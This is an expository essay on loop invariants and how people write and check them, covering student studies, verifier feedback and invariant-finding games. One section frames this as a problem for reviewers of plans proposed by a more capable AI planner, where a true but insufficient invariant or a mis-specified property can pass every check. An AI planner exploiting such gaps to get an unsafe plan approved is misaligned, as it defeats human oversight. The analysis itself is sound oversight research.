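# How well people understand, write and check invariants

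## What an invariant is and what a reviewer has to judge

An invariant is a statement that is true in every state a process can reach. The process may be a computer program, a protocol by which several machines share a resource, or a plan with many steps. A state is the value of every variable in the process at one moment. For example, "the two signals are never green together" is an invariant of a well-designed road junction. People who want to show that a long process is safe usually look for an invariant, because nobody can inspect every run of a process that may take millions of steps, but a single statement about all its states may be short enough to read and, with luck, to prove.

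Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare introduced this way of reasoning about programs in the late 1960s. In his essay *Teaching Concurrency*, Leslie Lamport (2009) called invariance the key to understanding systems in which several things happen at once, and added that few engineers or computer scientists have learned to think in terms of invariants. That is one very experienced person's impression rather than a measurement.

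### A loop that multiplies

Walter, Boskin and colleagues (2019), in *Gamification of Loop-Invariant Discovery from Code*, built an online game in which players supply invariants to a prover, meaning software that checks or constructs proofs mechanically. They explain the idea with a program that multiplies two natural numbers, n and m, by repeated addition:

```
cnt := 0
res := 0
while cnt < m:
    res := res + n
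    cnt := cnt + 1
```

With n = 2 and m = 3, the pair (cnt, res) runs through (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and then the loop stops. The guarantee, the end result that the proof has to establish, is res = n\*m. Running the program on 2 and 3 confirms the guarantee only for those inputs. To cover all inputs at once, the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after each pass of the loop. A good candidate is res = n\*cnt.

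The equation res = n\*cnt needs two checks. It holds on entry, because cnt and res are both 0 and 0 = n\*0. If it holds at the start of a pass and cnt is below m, the loop body runs and sets res to res + n, which equals n\*cnt + n, or n\*(cnt + 1). Since cnt + 1 is the new value of cnt, the equation holds again. A statement that passes both checks is an inductive invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every allowed step preserves it from any state satisfying it. Reasoning about one pass is then enough to cover any number of passes, but that reasoning must also hold for states that satisfy the statement and that the program never visits.

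This does not yet prove the guarantee. The loop ends when cnt is no longer below m, so at the end we know only that res = n\*cnt and that cnt is at least m. Both are true when n = 2, m = 3, cnt = 5 and res = 10, but the correct answer is 6. The program never reaches that state, but the proof so far does not rule it out. The missing statement is cnt <= m. It holds on entry because m is a natural number. Each pass preserves it because the body runs only when cnt is below m, and since these are whole numbers, cnt + 1 is at most m. When the loop ends, cnt is therefore both at least m and at most m, so cnt = m and res = n\*m. The two statements together are sufficient, meaning strong enough to imply the guarantee, but neither is sufficient alone.

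### True, and still not inductive

The next example, res <= n\*m, is true in every state the program reaches, because res equals n\*cnt, cnt never exceeds m, and n is never negative. It also holds in the unreachable state n = 2, m = 3, cnt = 0, res = 6, where n\*m is 6. Because cnt is below m in that state, the loop body runs, and one pass raises res to 8, which makes the statement false.

Such a state is called a counterexample to induction. It satisfies the statement, but one allowed step from it breaks the statement. The program can never be in this particular state, because res is 0 whenever cnt is 0, but res <= n\*m alone does not exclude it.

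*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines a statement P as inductive when I ⇒ P and P ∧ T ⇒ P′, where I describes the initial states, T describes the allowed steps, and P′ is the same statement after a step. It also shows that if P is an invariant, every counterexample to its induction must be unreachable. If the process could reach such a state, it could then take a step that makes P false, so P would not be an invariant.

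Such a counterexample is hard to interpret because the same kind of state can appear whether the statement is false or is true but too weak to be proved by induction on its own. A reader can tell the two cases apart only by finding out whether the process can reach that state. If it cannot, the repair is to add a statement that excludes the state. For example, adding res = n\*cnt and cnt <= m makes it possible to prove the step for res <= n\*m, because the new res is n\*(cnt + 1) and cnt + 1 is at most m. Su and colleagues call this "relatively inductive".

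A person can also be quite sure of a guarantee without knowing the invariant. Lamport imagines N processes in a ring. Each sets its own x from 0 to 1, copies its neighbour's x into its own y, then stops. When all have stopped, at least one y equals 1. The easy argument for this is that the last process to write its y must read a 1 from its neighbour. Lamport objects that what a process does depends on the current state, not on which processes wrote before it, and concludes that a person who cannot state the inductive invariant does not completely understand why the algorithm works. He leaves finding the invariant as a challenge. One that works is that every process past its first instruction has x = 1, and if all have stopped then some y = 1.

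### The wrong thing to prove

Any prover would accept the statement res >= 0, because it holds on entry and adding a natural number to a non-negative number cannot make it negative. But the statement is nearly useless, because a program that left res at 0 forever would also satisfy it.

If the guarantee is res = n\*m, the invariant res >= 0 is insufficient to prove it, and the prover reports the failure. If someone has written the guarantee itself as res >= 0, the invariant is true, inductive and sufficient, and every check succeeds, but the proof shows only that res is non-negative, not that it equals n\*m as intended.

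So a reviewer has four judgments to make about a proposed invariant. Is it true? Is it inductive? Is it sufficient? And is the property it serves the right property, meaning one that says what the people concerned want? The answers to the first three for the multiplication loop, with res = n\*m as the guarantee, come apart in almost every way:

| Statement | True? | Inductive by itself? | Sufficient? |
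|---|---|---|---|
| res = n\*cnt | yes | yes | no |
| res = n\*cnt and cnt <= m | yes | yes | yes |
| res <= n\*m | yes | no | no |
| if cnt >= m, then res = n\*m | yes | no | yes |
| res >= 0 | yes | yes | no |
| cnt < m | no | no | yes |

The fourth row is an example from Walter and colleagues. It directly implies the guarantee, but one pass of the loop breaks it when cnt = 2, res = 0, n = 2 and m = 3. The last row is correct, although it looks like a misprint. The statement cnt < m is false when the loop ends, so it contradicts the exit condition. A contradiction implies everything, including the guarantee, so a reviewer who asked only whether the invariant was strong enough would accept it.

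### Which judgments are mathematics

Truth, inductiveness and sufficiency are mathematical questions once the program and the guarantee are fixed, but a machine may not always be able to answer them. Walter, Cooper and Manolios (2021), in *A Reasoning Engine for the Gamification of Loop-Invariant Discovery*, describe software that sorts proposals into those that an actual run refutes, those that are inductive given what it has already proved, those that are redundant, and "potential" ones that may become inductive once further statements are added. They note that this sorting problem is undecidable because the formulas mix addition and multiplication, so they also need an "unknown" category. Truth can be harder to settle than inductiveness, which concerns a single step. Su and colleagues test truth by searching all runs up to some length, and they acknowledge that a false statement can survive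 if the search misses the run that violates it.

Walter and colleagues use "loop invariant" only for inductive statements, but in the wider sense the term covers any statement that is true before and after each pass. The statement res <= n\*m is a loop invariant only in the wider sense, so researchers who score people's answers have to make clear which definition they are using.

Whether a property is the right one depends on what people want. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Applied to 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 it might mean 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. One can state either reading exactly and prove a program correct against it. Nothing in logic favours one over the other, and as Lahiri puts it, there is no oracle for a specification's correctness other than the user. (A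 specification is a precise statement of what a program, system or plan must do.)

Machines can still help with this judgment if someone supplies examples of what is wanted. Lahiri reports a specification, labelled "strong" by expert reviewers, for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required the result to contain only elements found in both arrays, with no duplicates, so an empty list would always satisfy it. An automated test exposed this gap, which the experts had missed, by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

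A verifier can accept a program even when its formal contract doesn't match the English requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assembled 182 mismatched pairs of requirements and contracts, and the verifier for the programming language Dafny accepted every one of the programs. The benchmark's designers chose the pairs so that this would happen, so the result shows that the failure is possible but does not measure how common it is. *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on turning descriptions of programs into formal specifications, reports errors that nobody planted, 14 of them in the specifications for 300 test problems. In nine cases, a machine had already proved a theorem against the wrong statement when human reviewers found the mistake. Reviewers and proof attempts both caught three more. The remaining two passed human review and were found only when a proof attempt failed.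 These numbers are small, but they are evidence against relying on either check alone.

Industrial code has the same problem. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software, and the prover discharged all 49,280 proof obligations. One encryption routine still packed two bits into each coefficient whatever the settings, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proof for that routine covered only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow, so it could not catch the mistake. Tests against published answers for the larger versions found it.

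A formal statement that differs from what its writer meant is less dangerous if it is also false, because no proof of it will pass the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning the proof assistant Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. Since 0 + 0 = 0, this version is false. A competent reader would also spot the mistake quickly. Other statements can't be checked by a quick reading. When the post appeared, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's standard library.

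### Why this matters for reviewing plans

A planner more capable than its reviewer may supply both a plan and the invariant that is supposed to make it safe. Language models already supply invariants for hardware. In Su and colleagues' system, a model proposes an invariant, a checker returns counterexamples, and the model tries again. This produced a proof that two processor designs comply with their published standard, with a simplified stand-in for multiplication and division. Several proposals for plan review rest on the hope that a reviewer who cannot follow a plan can still read a one-sentence invariant and leave the proof to a machine. But the reviewer must still judge whether the invariant the planner chose is enough to make the plan safe, which the machine cannot do. A similar problem arose in November 2026, when five specialists examined OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum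 Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. Reviewers who knew the subject less well might not have noticed the weakness.

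### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose an experiment shows people twenty proposed invariants, fifteen correct and five incorrect, and reports that they judged 75 percent of them correctly. One reviewer could get that score by approving all twenty, which provides no protection against incorrect invariants. Another could get it by rejecting all five incorrect invariants and five of the correct ones, which wastes some of the planner's time but lets no incorrect invariant through.

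The first reviewer has an acceptance bias, a tendency to judge a statement correct whether or not it is. The same bias affects research on lie detection. *Deceptively simple* explains that when true messages outnumber false ones, a person inclined to believe everything will probably score above 50 percent and seem to have an ability they lack. Even with equal numbers, an average can hide a difference between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, in which untrained people were right 54 percent of the time overall. They recognised 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, which is below chance. There is no reason to expect these percentages to hold for invariants, since judging a speaker is a different task from judging a formula. But the same arithmetic applies, and so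 does the remedy in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, which is to report accuracy on truths, accuracy on lies and overall accuracy, along with the proportions of truths and lies.

Amster and colleagues report their tool's accuracy separately for faithful and wrong formal statements, and their results show why both figures matter. In the tool, one language model translates a formal statement back into English without having seen the original requirement, and a second model compares the two texts. The baseline was a single model that saw the requirement and the formal statement together and had the same list of harmless rewordings. On statements written in Lean, the tool raised the average of the two accuracy figures from 83.2 to 87.9 percent. The improvement came entirely from approving more of the faithful statements, while the share of wrong statements approved also rose, from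 4.1 to 11.6 percent. Whether that is progress depends on which mistake is worse, and when the decision is whether to approve a dangerous plan, it is presumably worse to approve a wrong statement than to reject a faithful one.

A single accuracy figure is even less informative when the planner is capable, because most of the invariants it proposes will be correct. If 99 of its 100 invariants are correct, a reviewer who approves all of them is right 99 percent of the time.

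## How students learn to write loop invariants

Classrooms are a good place to study how people go wrong with invariants, because teachers can set one problem to a whole class and keep every wrong answer. The main limitation of these studies is that students write invariants, while a reviewer judges one that somebody else wrote. The two skills probably overlap, because a student who hands in a false invariant has usually also judged it to be true.

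### Writing the invariant before the code

At Åbo Akademi University in Finland, students of invariant based programming write a program's precondition (what must hold before it starts), its postcondition and its loop invariants before they write any code. Mannila (2010), in *Invariant Based Programming in Education*, examined 129 solutions by 23 of these students. Two of the six problems came from the start of the course, two from near the end and two from the exam. The problems got progressively harder. At first the teacher supplied the logical vocabulary, such as a predicate isOdd(x), but later the students had to define their own and use quantifiers, the logical expressions for "every" and "some".

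Mistakes in the invariant were the most common kind throughout the course. Mannila sorted them into nine types and classed five as severe. In these, the invariant left out something essential, was too strong, was written for a program that solved the wrong problem, or had wrong or missing bounds on a variable or a quantifier. The four milder types were malformed quantifiers, other imprecise notation, undeclared variables, and a missing link between a variable and the property it records.

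Only 31 percent of the solutions in the first exercise set had a completely correct invariant, and that share rose slightly afterwards. The share of invariants without severe errors rose from 45 percent in the first set to 53 percent in the second and 60 percent in the exam, even though the problems got harder. Twelve students made fewer invariant errors in the exam than at the start, seven made more, and four made the same number.

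One of Mannila's examples of claiming too much uses a variable isSorted that should end up True if an array is in order and False if it isn't. Suppose the program starts with isSorted = True, reads the array from left to right with an index k, and sets isSorted to False when it finds an element smaller than the one before. On the array 2, 5, 3, isSorted is True at k = 0 and k = 1, and False at k = 2. The faulty invariant is isSorted = False, which is wrong at the first two positions. It gives one value the variable can take instead of the rule that determines it. The correct invariant is isSorted = sorted(A, 0, k), where the right side is true if the elements from 0 to k are in order. Both sides are true at the first two positions and false at the third, so the invariant holds at all three.

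Some students wrote sorted(A, 0, k) by itself. Mannila counts this as one of the milder errors, since the student had the right ingredients and a human reader can work out what was meant. A prover would reject it, because the bare statement is false for the array 2, 5, 3 once k reaches 2. A teacher grading homework can reasonably read such a statement charitably, but a reviewer who silently repairs it has approved something different from what the prover will check.

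Errors in the bounds of variables became more frequent as the course went on, against the general trend. Typically, a bound was off by one or an upper bound was missing, the same omission as leaving cnt <= m out of the invariant for the multiplication loop. Mannila suggests that students were careless under pressure, since no compiler was checking their work and the exam left no time for proper proofs.

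In one of the later assignments, many students also left out a property that the program never changes. Of the invariants in the second exercise set, 22 percent were incomplete; without this omission, it would have been 9 percent. Such a property is presumably easy to miss because no line of code draws attention to it.

Mannila concludes that finding the invariant was hard but possible for beginners, and that their main difficulty was putting an informal idea into logical notation.

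### 160 wrong answers to one question

In *Tool-Aided Loop Invariant Development*, Fowler, Kraemer and colleagues (2021) asked students to write the missing loop invariant, given a specification and otherwise finished code for appending one queue, Q, to the end of another, P. The task needs no quantifiers, which removes much of the notational difficulty. Over three semesters, 272 third-year software engineering students worked on it in 105 groups of two or three.

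```
while len(Q) >= 1:
    remove the first entry of Q and call it I
    add I to the end of P
```

In the course's notation, #P and #Q are the starting values of the queues P and Q, and o joins two sequences. The guarantee is P = #P o #Q. The precondition is len(P) + len(Q) <= 3, because a queue in this exercise holds at most three entries. If P starts as "a" and Q as "bc", the loop changes them to "ab" and "c", then to "abc" and an empty queue. P o Q is "abc" at the start and after each step, so the invariant is P o Q = #P o #Q.

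The groups reported 256 attempts, 96 of them correct. The table breaks down the other 160 and shows what the code implies about each.

| Answer | Times | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| len(P) + len(Q) <= 3 | 21 | true and inductive, but too weak |
| the length of P as it changes, such as len(P) = len(#P) + 1 | 19 | false except after the first pass |
| len(P) + len(Q) = len(#P) + len(#Q) | 17 | true and inductive, but too weak |
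| P described with a piece of the current Q | 17 | false |
| #Q = P o Q | 14 | false unless P starts empty |
| len(Q) != 0 | 13 | false when the loop ends |
| P = #P o #Q | 11 | false until the loop ends |
| len(P) <= 3 | 7 | true, but neither inductive nor strong enough |
| an answer that reverses a queue, such as #Q = Reverse(P) o Q | 7 | false |
| Q o P = #P o #Q | 5 | false |
| other | 29 | mixed |

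If the answers with pieces and reversals all resembled the published examples, 86 of the 160 were false and 45 were true but too weak. Seven of those 45 were also not inductive. The statement len(P) <= 3 is true in every run, but it is not inductive because it allows a state in which P is full and Q still has an entry, and the next pass would put a fourth entry into P.

Of the false answers, #Q = P o Q is the one a reader is most likely to accept. The loop body always preserves it, so only the check on entry can expose it, and only when P starts non-empty. When P starts empty, it holds at every step, so a reader who tests only that simplest example could easily approve it.

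The answer len(Q) != 0 is the loop condition. It is false when the loop ends, so it implies the guarantee only by contradiction, as cnt < m does in the multiplication example. Another 32 answers, a fifth of the total, just repeat the precondition or the postcondition.

Fowler and colleagues also note that 48 percent of the wrong answers concern the sizes of the queues. A statement about sizes alone cannot be sufficient here, because the guarantee specifies the order of the entries as well as their number.

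### Which errors a verifier's feedback corrects

The students' verifier breaks a proof into separate conditions and shows which ones it could not prove. When the invariant is "true", it can't prove that P has room for the next entry or that P ends up equal to #P o #Q. With either len(P) + len(Q) <= 3 or len(P) + len(Q) = len(#P) + len(#Q) as the invariant, it can prove the first condition but not the second. Groups that submitted one of these were likely to find a sufficient invariant on their next attempt. Fowler and colleagues think the feedback had by then directed their attention to the right part of the problem.

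It did not always work. Some groups resubmitted near-copies of the precondition or of statements about the growing length of P. The verifier reports that a condition remains unproved, but it doesn't show a student when the whole approach is hopeless.

*Formal Reasoning Using an Iterative Approach with an Integrated Web IDE* (Kabbani, Welch and colleagues, 2015) describes how a student can work towards a correct invariant using a verifier for the same teaching language, RESOLVE. The example program moves the entries of a stack S one by one onto a stack T, which reverses their order. If S is "ab" and T is "c", the result should be "bac". The student starts with "true", which is too weak. The student next writes a statement about the number of entries left in S, which lets the verifier prove that the program never takes an entry from an empty stack. The student then adds the postcondition, T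 = Reverse(#S) o #T. The invariant is now strong enough to prove the result, but it is false until the loop ends, so the verifier cannot prove the invariant itself. Replacing T with Reverse(S) o T on the left-hand side fixes this. After one pass, S is "b" and T is "ac", so Reverse(S) o T is "bac", as it is at the start and end of the loop.

So this kind of feedback catches every error of truth, inductiveness or sufficiency, at least in the sense that a faulty invariant does not pass. The proof also fails if the invariant omits a bound that the proof needs. Syntax errors and undeclared variables are caught before any proof is attempted.

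But the verifier does little to explain the errors it rejects. It rejects len(P) <= 3, which is true, in much the same way as it rejects a false statement. Kabbani and colleagues note that their tool can't produce counterexamples, which some online games give their players.

Mannila's students also made the error of solving the wrong problem, which no such feedback corrects. If the student's postcondition describes the wrong problem too, every check can succeed, as with the guarantee res >= 0 in the multiplication example. Fowler's students could not make this mistake because their teachers supplied the specification.

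On three assignments where the prover could help, between 60 and 90 percent of the invariants written by Kabbani and colleagues' students were correct. Insufficient invariants were the most common failure on each of these assignments. On a fourth assignment, where the prover could not help establish the invariants, only 30 percent were correct. That assignment also involved harder mathematics, so the drop doesn't show how much the prover helped.

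The typical error of partly competent students may be writing invariants that are too weak. In a course that used Frama-C, a tool for analysing and verifying C programs, *Experience Report* (2021) found that the weakest students had trouble finding an invariant at all, while students with a C grade could write one but struggled to make it strong enough to prove the postcondition. If this pattern is general, a reviewer with moderate training would reject false invariants more reliably than weak ones. This is a guess based on two courses in which nobody was reviewing invariants.

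A controlled trial from Macquarie University in Australia provides better evidence on the value of tools. Lay (2023), in *Compiler support for learning program invariants*, compared the traditional way of teaching invariants, identified through an extensive survey, with a method in which a compiler supports the learner. The trial found no conclusive difference in how fast or how deeply people learned, though Lay saw indications that compiler support is valuable and called for larger trials. The trial may have been too small to detect a useful effect, but its result doesn't support the idea that tools make invariants easy to learn.

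### Correct answers without full explanations

Fowler and colleagues asked students to write invariants and explain their reasoning, and rated each explanation as showing holistic, partial or no understanding. In the last of the three semesters, 43 groups typed their explanations online. They submitted 38 correct invariants, but only 11 of the explanations showed holistic understanding, while 24 showed partial understanding and eight showed none. The researchers included "guess" among the words in the explanations that they considered worth a teacher's attention.

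Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that a short written answer is an imperfect measure of what someone understands. How the answers were collected also mattered, since earlier groups, who wrote in a table on paper, showed holistic understanding less often. Still, the ratings had some predictive value. Of the eight groups that showed no understanding, four completed the next activity and three completed the one after that. Of the other 35 groups, 30 completed the next activity and 28 completed the one after that.

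Reviewers cannot tell from a successful verification whether a group understood the loop or adjusted a formula until the errors disappeared. A group that only adjusted the formula has a valid proof but may be unable to tell whether the invariant would still be right if the program changed slightly.

### Drawing the invariant

If notation is the main obstacle, teachers can postpone it. *Graphical Loop Invariant Based Programming*, by Brieven, Liénardy and colleagues, describes how first-year students at the University of Liège are taught to draw the invariant as a picture of the loop partway through its execution. To multiply all the whole numbers from a to b, a student draws a number line and cuts it with a vertical bar. The numbers to the left of the bar are "already multiplied in p", the numbers to the right are still "to be multiplied", and i labels the first number on the right. The picture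 corresponds to the formal invariant a <= i <= b + 1 and p = a × (a + 1) × … × (i − 1).

Students then work out the code from the picture. When they slide the bar to the far left, nothing has been multiplied yet, so i starts at a and p at 1. When they slide it right until nothing remains to multiply, i is b + 1, so the loop must stop there. Each pass multiplies p by i and then increases i by one. With a = 2 and b = 4, the pair (i, p) goes through (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 6) and (5, 24). The drawing rules also require students to mark the boundaries, where Mannila's students made more errors as their course went on.

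Brieven and Donnet (2026), in *Assessing Graphical Loop Invariant Based Programming Performance in a CS1 Course*, tested the method on two problems. In the first, 49 students wrote a program to compress an array of zeros and ones. In the second, 38 of them wrote one to print a monthly calendar. They worked on paper and had an hour for each problem. Some received no diagram, some a diagram with blanks to fill in, and some a finished diagram, while others had to draw their own. All had already learned the method, so the experiment compares kinds of help and can't show whether the training was worthwhile.

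The students with a complete diagram did best. Seven of their 23 programs had no errors, and none ran forever, whereas in each session at least one program by a student without a diagram did. They also made fewer mistakes about when the loop should stop. Brieven and Donnet call this strong evidence that the method helps students write correct code, which seems to overstate the results. Each group had between nine and 13 students, one teaching assistant did nearly all the scoring, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference in errors between groups. Among students who finished their programs for the calendar problem, those with no diagram did better than those with a complete one.

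The other two forms of help were less successful. About a third of the students who had to fill in blanks on the first problem found the diagram confusing. Students who drew their own earned a median of 2 points out of 5 for the drawing. On the array problem, seven of the 12 left out the array meant to hold the result. A few students wrote working code despite a poor diagram, and a reasonable diagram did not always lead to a complete program.

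Six of the students who received a finished, correct invariant reported that they couldn't use it effectively, and two of those six did not understand the purpose of a variable k in the calendar diagram. Brieven and Donnet came to agree that the diagram was confusing, because it used one variable for both the position in the calendar and the date. They have since drawn a version with two variables. A planner could confuse a reviewer in the same way, without intending to mislead, by choosing a compact invariant over a readable one.

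These diagrams are informal, so a prover can't check them directly. *CAFÉ, an automated feedback tool to approach Formal Methods* (2026) describes an early prototype that translates a student's diagram and C code into Dafny for verification.

### Using or judging an invariant that someone else supplies

Students in these experiments were never asked to accept or reject a mixture of correct and incorrect invariants. Mannila's course included exercises in which students read a finished invariant diagram and explained what the program accomplished, but she analysed only the exercises in which they constructed programs. Brieven and Donnet gave some students a finished invariant, but it was always correct, and the students had to use it, not judge it. The studies therefore have no separate accuracy figures for correct and incorrect invariants and can't show whether students have an acceptance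 bias.

*Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (Carreira, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment at the University of Porto. Fourteen master's students had 30 minutes for each of two verification problems in Dafny, and could use ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) on only one of them. They averaged 17.39 points out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. (The paper also gives the gain as 5.04 points, but the difference between the averages and the centre of the confidence interval are both 8.03.) Without ChatGPT, only five of the 14 passed, although the students had just finished the Dafny part of their course.

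ChatGPT helped students less with specifications than with code. In this study, specifications include contracts, invariants and the bookkeeping variables that a proof needs. On tasks that required both, students with ChatGPT scored 2.92 points lower on the specification than on the code. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, so this gap may have narrowed.

The students' judgments of ChatGPT's answers are more relevant to review. Seven said they trusted ChatGPT and seven said they did not, and their trust did not closely match their results. One student scored zero alone and 19 with ChatGPT, yet still distrusted it. Another, who was tired and got working code quickly, "strongly trusted" it. A third received a correct solution, did not recognise that it was correct and started telling the model to revise it. Only two students said they trusted ChatGPT because they could check its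 suggestions with Dafny, although all 14 had the verifier on their computers.

These are anecdotes from very few students, but they include both kinds of mistake that a reviewer can make or nearly make, by rejecting something correct or by trusting something because it arrived quickly. Carreira and colleagues also cite an experiment by Capozucca and colleagues with the B-method, another specification language. In that experiment, an AI assistant did not make students' specifications more correct, and students who trusted it less wrote better ones.

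### What students can show about professionals

The percentages in these studies shouldn't be applied to the professionals who would review a dangerous plan, because professionals have more practice than students and can take more than half an hour. Schoolderman, Smetsers and van Eekelen (2019) defend using students as stand-ins for engineers on the ground that every academically trained engineer was once a student. If students can learn to verify a small program, engineers probably can too, but students' failures don't imply that engineers would fail.

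General experience may help less than one would expect. About half of Mannila's students were in their first or second year, and the rest had studied for at least three years. She found no difference between the two groups in exam scores or in the type and frequency of their errors. (The paper prints p < 0.05 beside the test statistic, but Z = −0.992 is far from significant.) With about a dozen students in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable. The study also compared students only with other students, all of them new to this method.

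The types of error are more useful than the rates because researchers can look for the same types in experts. Some should disappear with practice, such as proposing the loop's own condition as its invariant or forgetting what a quantifier looks like. But people who understand invariants well can still omit a bound, leave out a fact about something that never changes, or assume that a queue starts out empty. Bound errors became more common in Mannila's course while her students were getting better at finding invariants, which suggests that learning the concept does not by itself prevent them. If experts also have characteristic errors, these oversights are the most likely candidates, and researchers could look for them in experts' published proofs and their work with verification tools.

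## Online games in which players supply invariants to a prover

Unlike students, players of InvGame are not taught what an invariant is before they write one. In the game, which Dimitar Bounov and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, presented in 2018, a player sees rows of numbers and types expressions that fit every row. Each row gives the values of a program's variables at one pass through a loop, but the player sees neither the program nor its guarantee. According to UC San Diego's *PB Proof Games*, the project's web page, players therefore propose loop invariants without being aware of it. A solver then tests which of their expressions are loop invariants.

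For the program that multiplies n and m by repeated addition, with inputs 6 and 7, the table would begin and end like this:

| n | m | cnt | res |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 42 |

A player who notices that res is always n times cnt can type res = n\*cnt, which is one of the two invariants the proof needs. Bounov writes in *Toward Gamification and Crowdsourcing of Software Verification* that the game requires only high-school algebra and a liking for number puzzles.

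The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Walter and colleagues report that the players together found the invariants needed to prove 10 of 14 benchmark programs that the leading automated tools of the time could not prove. Bounov describes this as non-experts outperforming the tools. But because the tools had failed on all 14 programs, the result shows that players could add something to the tools, not which would do better on an ordinary mix of programs. The score is also collective, because several players' invariants could be pooled.

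### Points for expressions that fit the data

Walter and colleagues built their own copy of InvGame to compare it with a game that shows the code. In this trace version, a player sees the table for one fixed input. The game accepts an expression if it is true in every row, is not true by logic alone, and does not follow from expressions already accepted. A player completes a level by supplying invariants that prove the hidden guarantee, or by getting six expressions accepted.

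The second route has little to do with proof. In the table above, n = 6, m = 7 and cnt <= 7 all fit every row, but none of them is an invariant, because n and m are inputs that could be any natural numbers. Players who type n = 6 may sincerely believe it is an invariant, since the table doesn't show which columns are inputs.

True expressions can be just as useless. If a player submits cnt >= -5, then cnt >= -4, and so on up to cnt >= 0, the game accepts all six because each is slightly stronger than the one before. This completes the level, although the six together mean only that cnt is never negative. In the reverse order, the game would accept only cnt >= 0. Walter and colleagues call such tactics "cheesing", a gamers' word for making progress without doing what the designer intended.

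A bonus for stronger expressions does not obviously solve this. *Synthesizing Loop Invariants Through a Multiplayer Game* (Jha, 2017) describes a game related to InvGame in which several people share a puzzle and earn extra points for an expression that implies an earlier one without being equivalent to it. For example, y = 3 earns a bonus after y > 0. By that rule alone, five of the six expressions about cnt would also earn a bonus, though Jha's game also gives players power-ups for avoiding expressions similar to their earlier ones. A more basic difficulty is that the strongest expression that fits a table describes the table itself. If no solver checked the expressions against the program, a bonus for strength would favour n = 6 over anything general. The same incentive would apply to any person or machine rewarded for invariants that match a record of past runs.

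Hiding the goal from players causes trouble even when they are trying to help. StormBound, an earlier game, showed variables' values as magic symbols and runes. In *Aaron Tomb on crowd-sourced formal verification* (2014), an interview by the AI safety research institute MIRI, one of the game's developers explains that players found some useful annotations but missed others that a complete proof needed. The developers planned to reveal more about what the proof was for.

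### A game that shows the code and the guarantee

In Walter and colleagues' own game, which appeared in 2019, the player sees the program and the guarantee, and can run the program on any input. The only way to complete a level is to supply invariants that prove the guarantee. After each proposal a reasoning engine, built on a theorem prover, sorts the proposal and responds:

| Verdict | Meaning | What the player sees |
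|---|---|---|
| false | an actual run violates the expression | that run, with the offending rows in red |
| redundant | the expression is always true, or follows from inductive invariants already accepted | an explanation |
| potential | the engine can neither refute the expression nor yet prove it inductive | on request, one state that satisfies it and the next state, which does not |
| inductive | the engine can prove the expression inductive, given what it has already accepted | a new state to exclude, unless the level is finished |

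In the state to exclude, every invariant accepted so far holds and the loop would stop, but the guarantee is false. The invariants are therefore not yet sufficient, and the player's next task is to find a true statement that rules the state out.

In their 2021 paper on the engine, Walter and colleagues work through a level about whole-number square roots. The guarantee is cnt² <= n and n < (cnt + 1)², so for n = 46 the program should end with cnt = 6. A program of this kind adds up odd numbers:

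```
cnt := 0
odd := 1
sqr := 1
while sqr <= n:
    cnt := cnt + 1
    odd := odd + 2
    sqr := sqr + odd
```

The player begins with three easy observations: `odd` is at least 1, `odd` is an odd number, and `cnt` is never negative. The engine accepts all three as inductive. After trying a few inputs, the player sees that `sqr` is always a perfect square and proposes `sqr = (cnt + 1)²`. This is true, and the proof needs it, but the engine labels it "potential".

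A counterexample to induction shows why. Take n = 10, cnt = 0, sqr = 1 and odd = 5. All four statements hold in this state. One pass of the loop changes cnt to 1, odd to 7 and sqr to 8, but (1 + 1)² is 4. The program never reaches the starting state, because odd is 1 whenever cnt is 0, but the player has not yet told the engine how the two variables are related. The player tries sqr >= odd, which is inductive and excludes this state, but not every state that leads to the same failure. If cnt = 1, sqr = 4 and odd = 1, one pass changes cnt to 2 and sqr to 7, but (2 + 1)² is 9.

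The player then sees that odd = 2\*cnt + 1. The engine accepts this as inductive and automatically promotes sqr = (cnt + 1)² from potential to inductive. It also removes three earlier statements that now follow from the others. Only one more statement is needed, which Walter and colleagues leave to the reader. The statement cnt² <= n works because the loop body runs only when (cnt + 1)² is at most n.

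Unlike the students' verifier for RESOLVE, this engine can distinguish a false statement from a true one that it needs help to prove, provided it finds a run that violates the false one.

The feedback also depends on every program in the game meeting its guarantee. When the engine shows a state in which the guarantee fails, the player can safely assume that the program never reaches it. A reviewer of a real plan can't assume this, because such a state may be unreachable or may be an accident that the plan will cause.

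### Who finished the code version

To compare the two versions, Walter and colleagues recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk, with a notice in capital letters that the task required programming experience. After each person consented, the system randomly assigned them one version. The researchers adjusted the odds during the study to get enough attempts at every level in both versions. Each player received the multiplication program as a tutorial and five of the other 11 programs. Players earned 80 cents for each level they completed and $2 for answering a final survey, which they could open at any time.

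| | Trace version | Code version |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting players who never loaded a level | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Consenting players who completed at least one level | 51.5% | 16.4% |
| Programs proved by a single player | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
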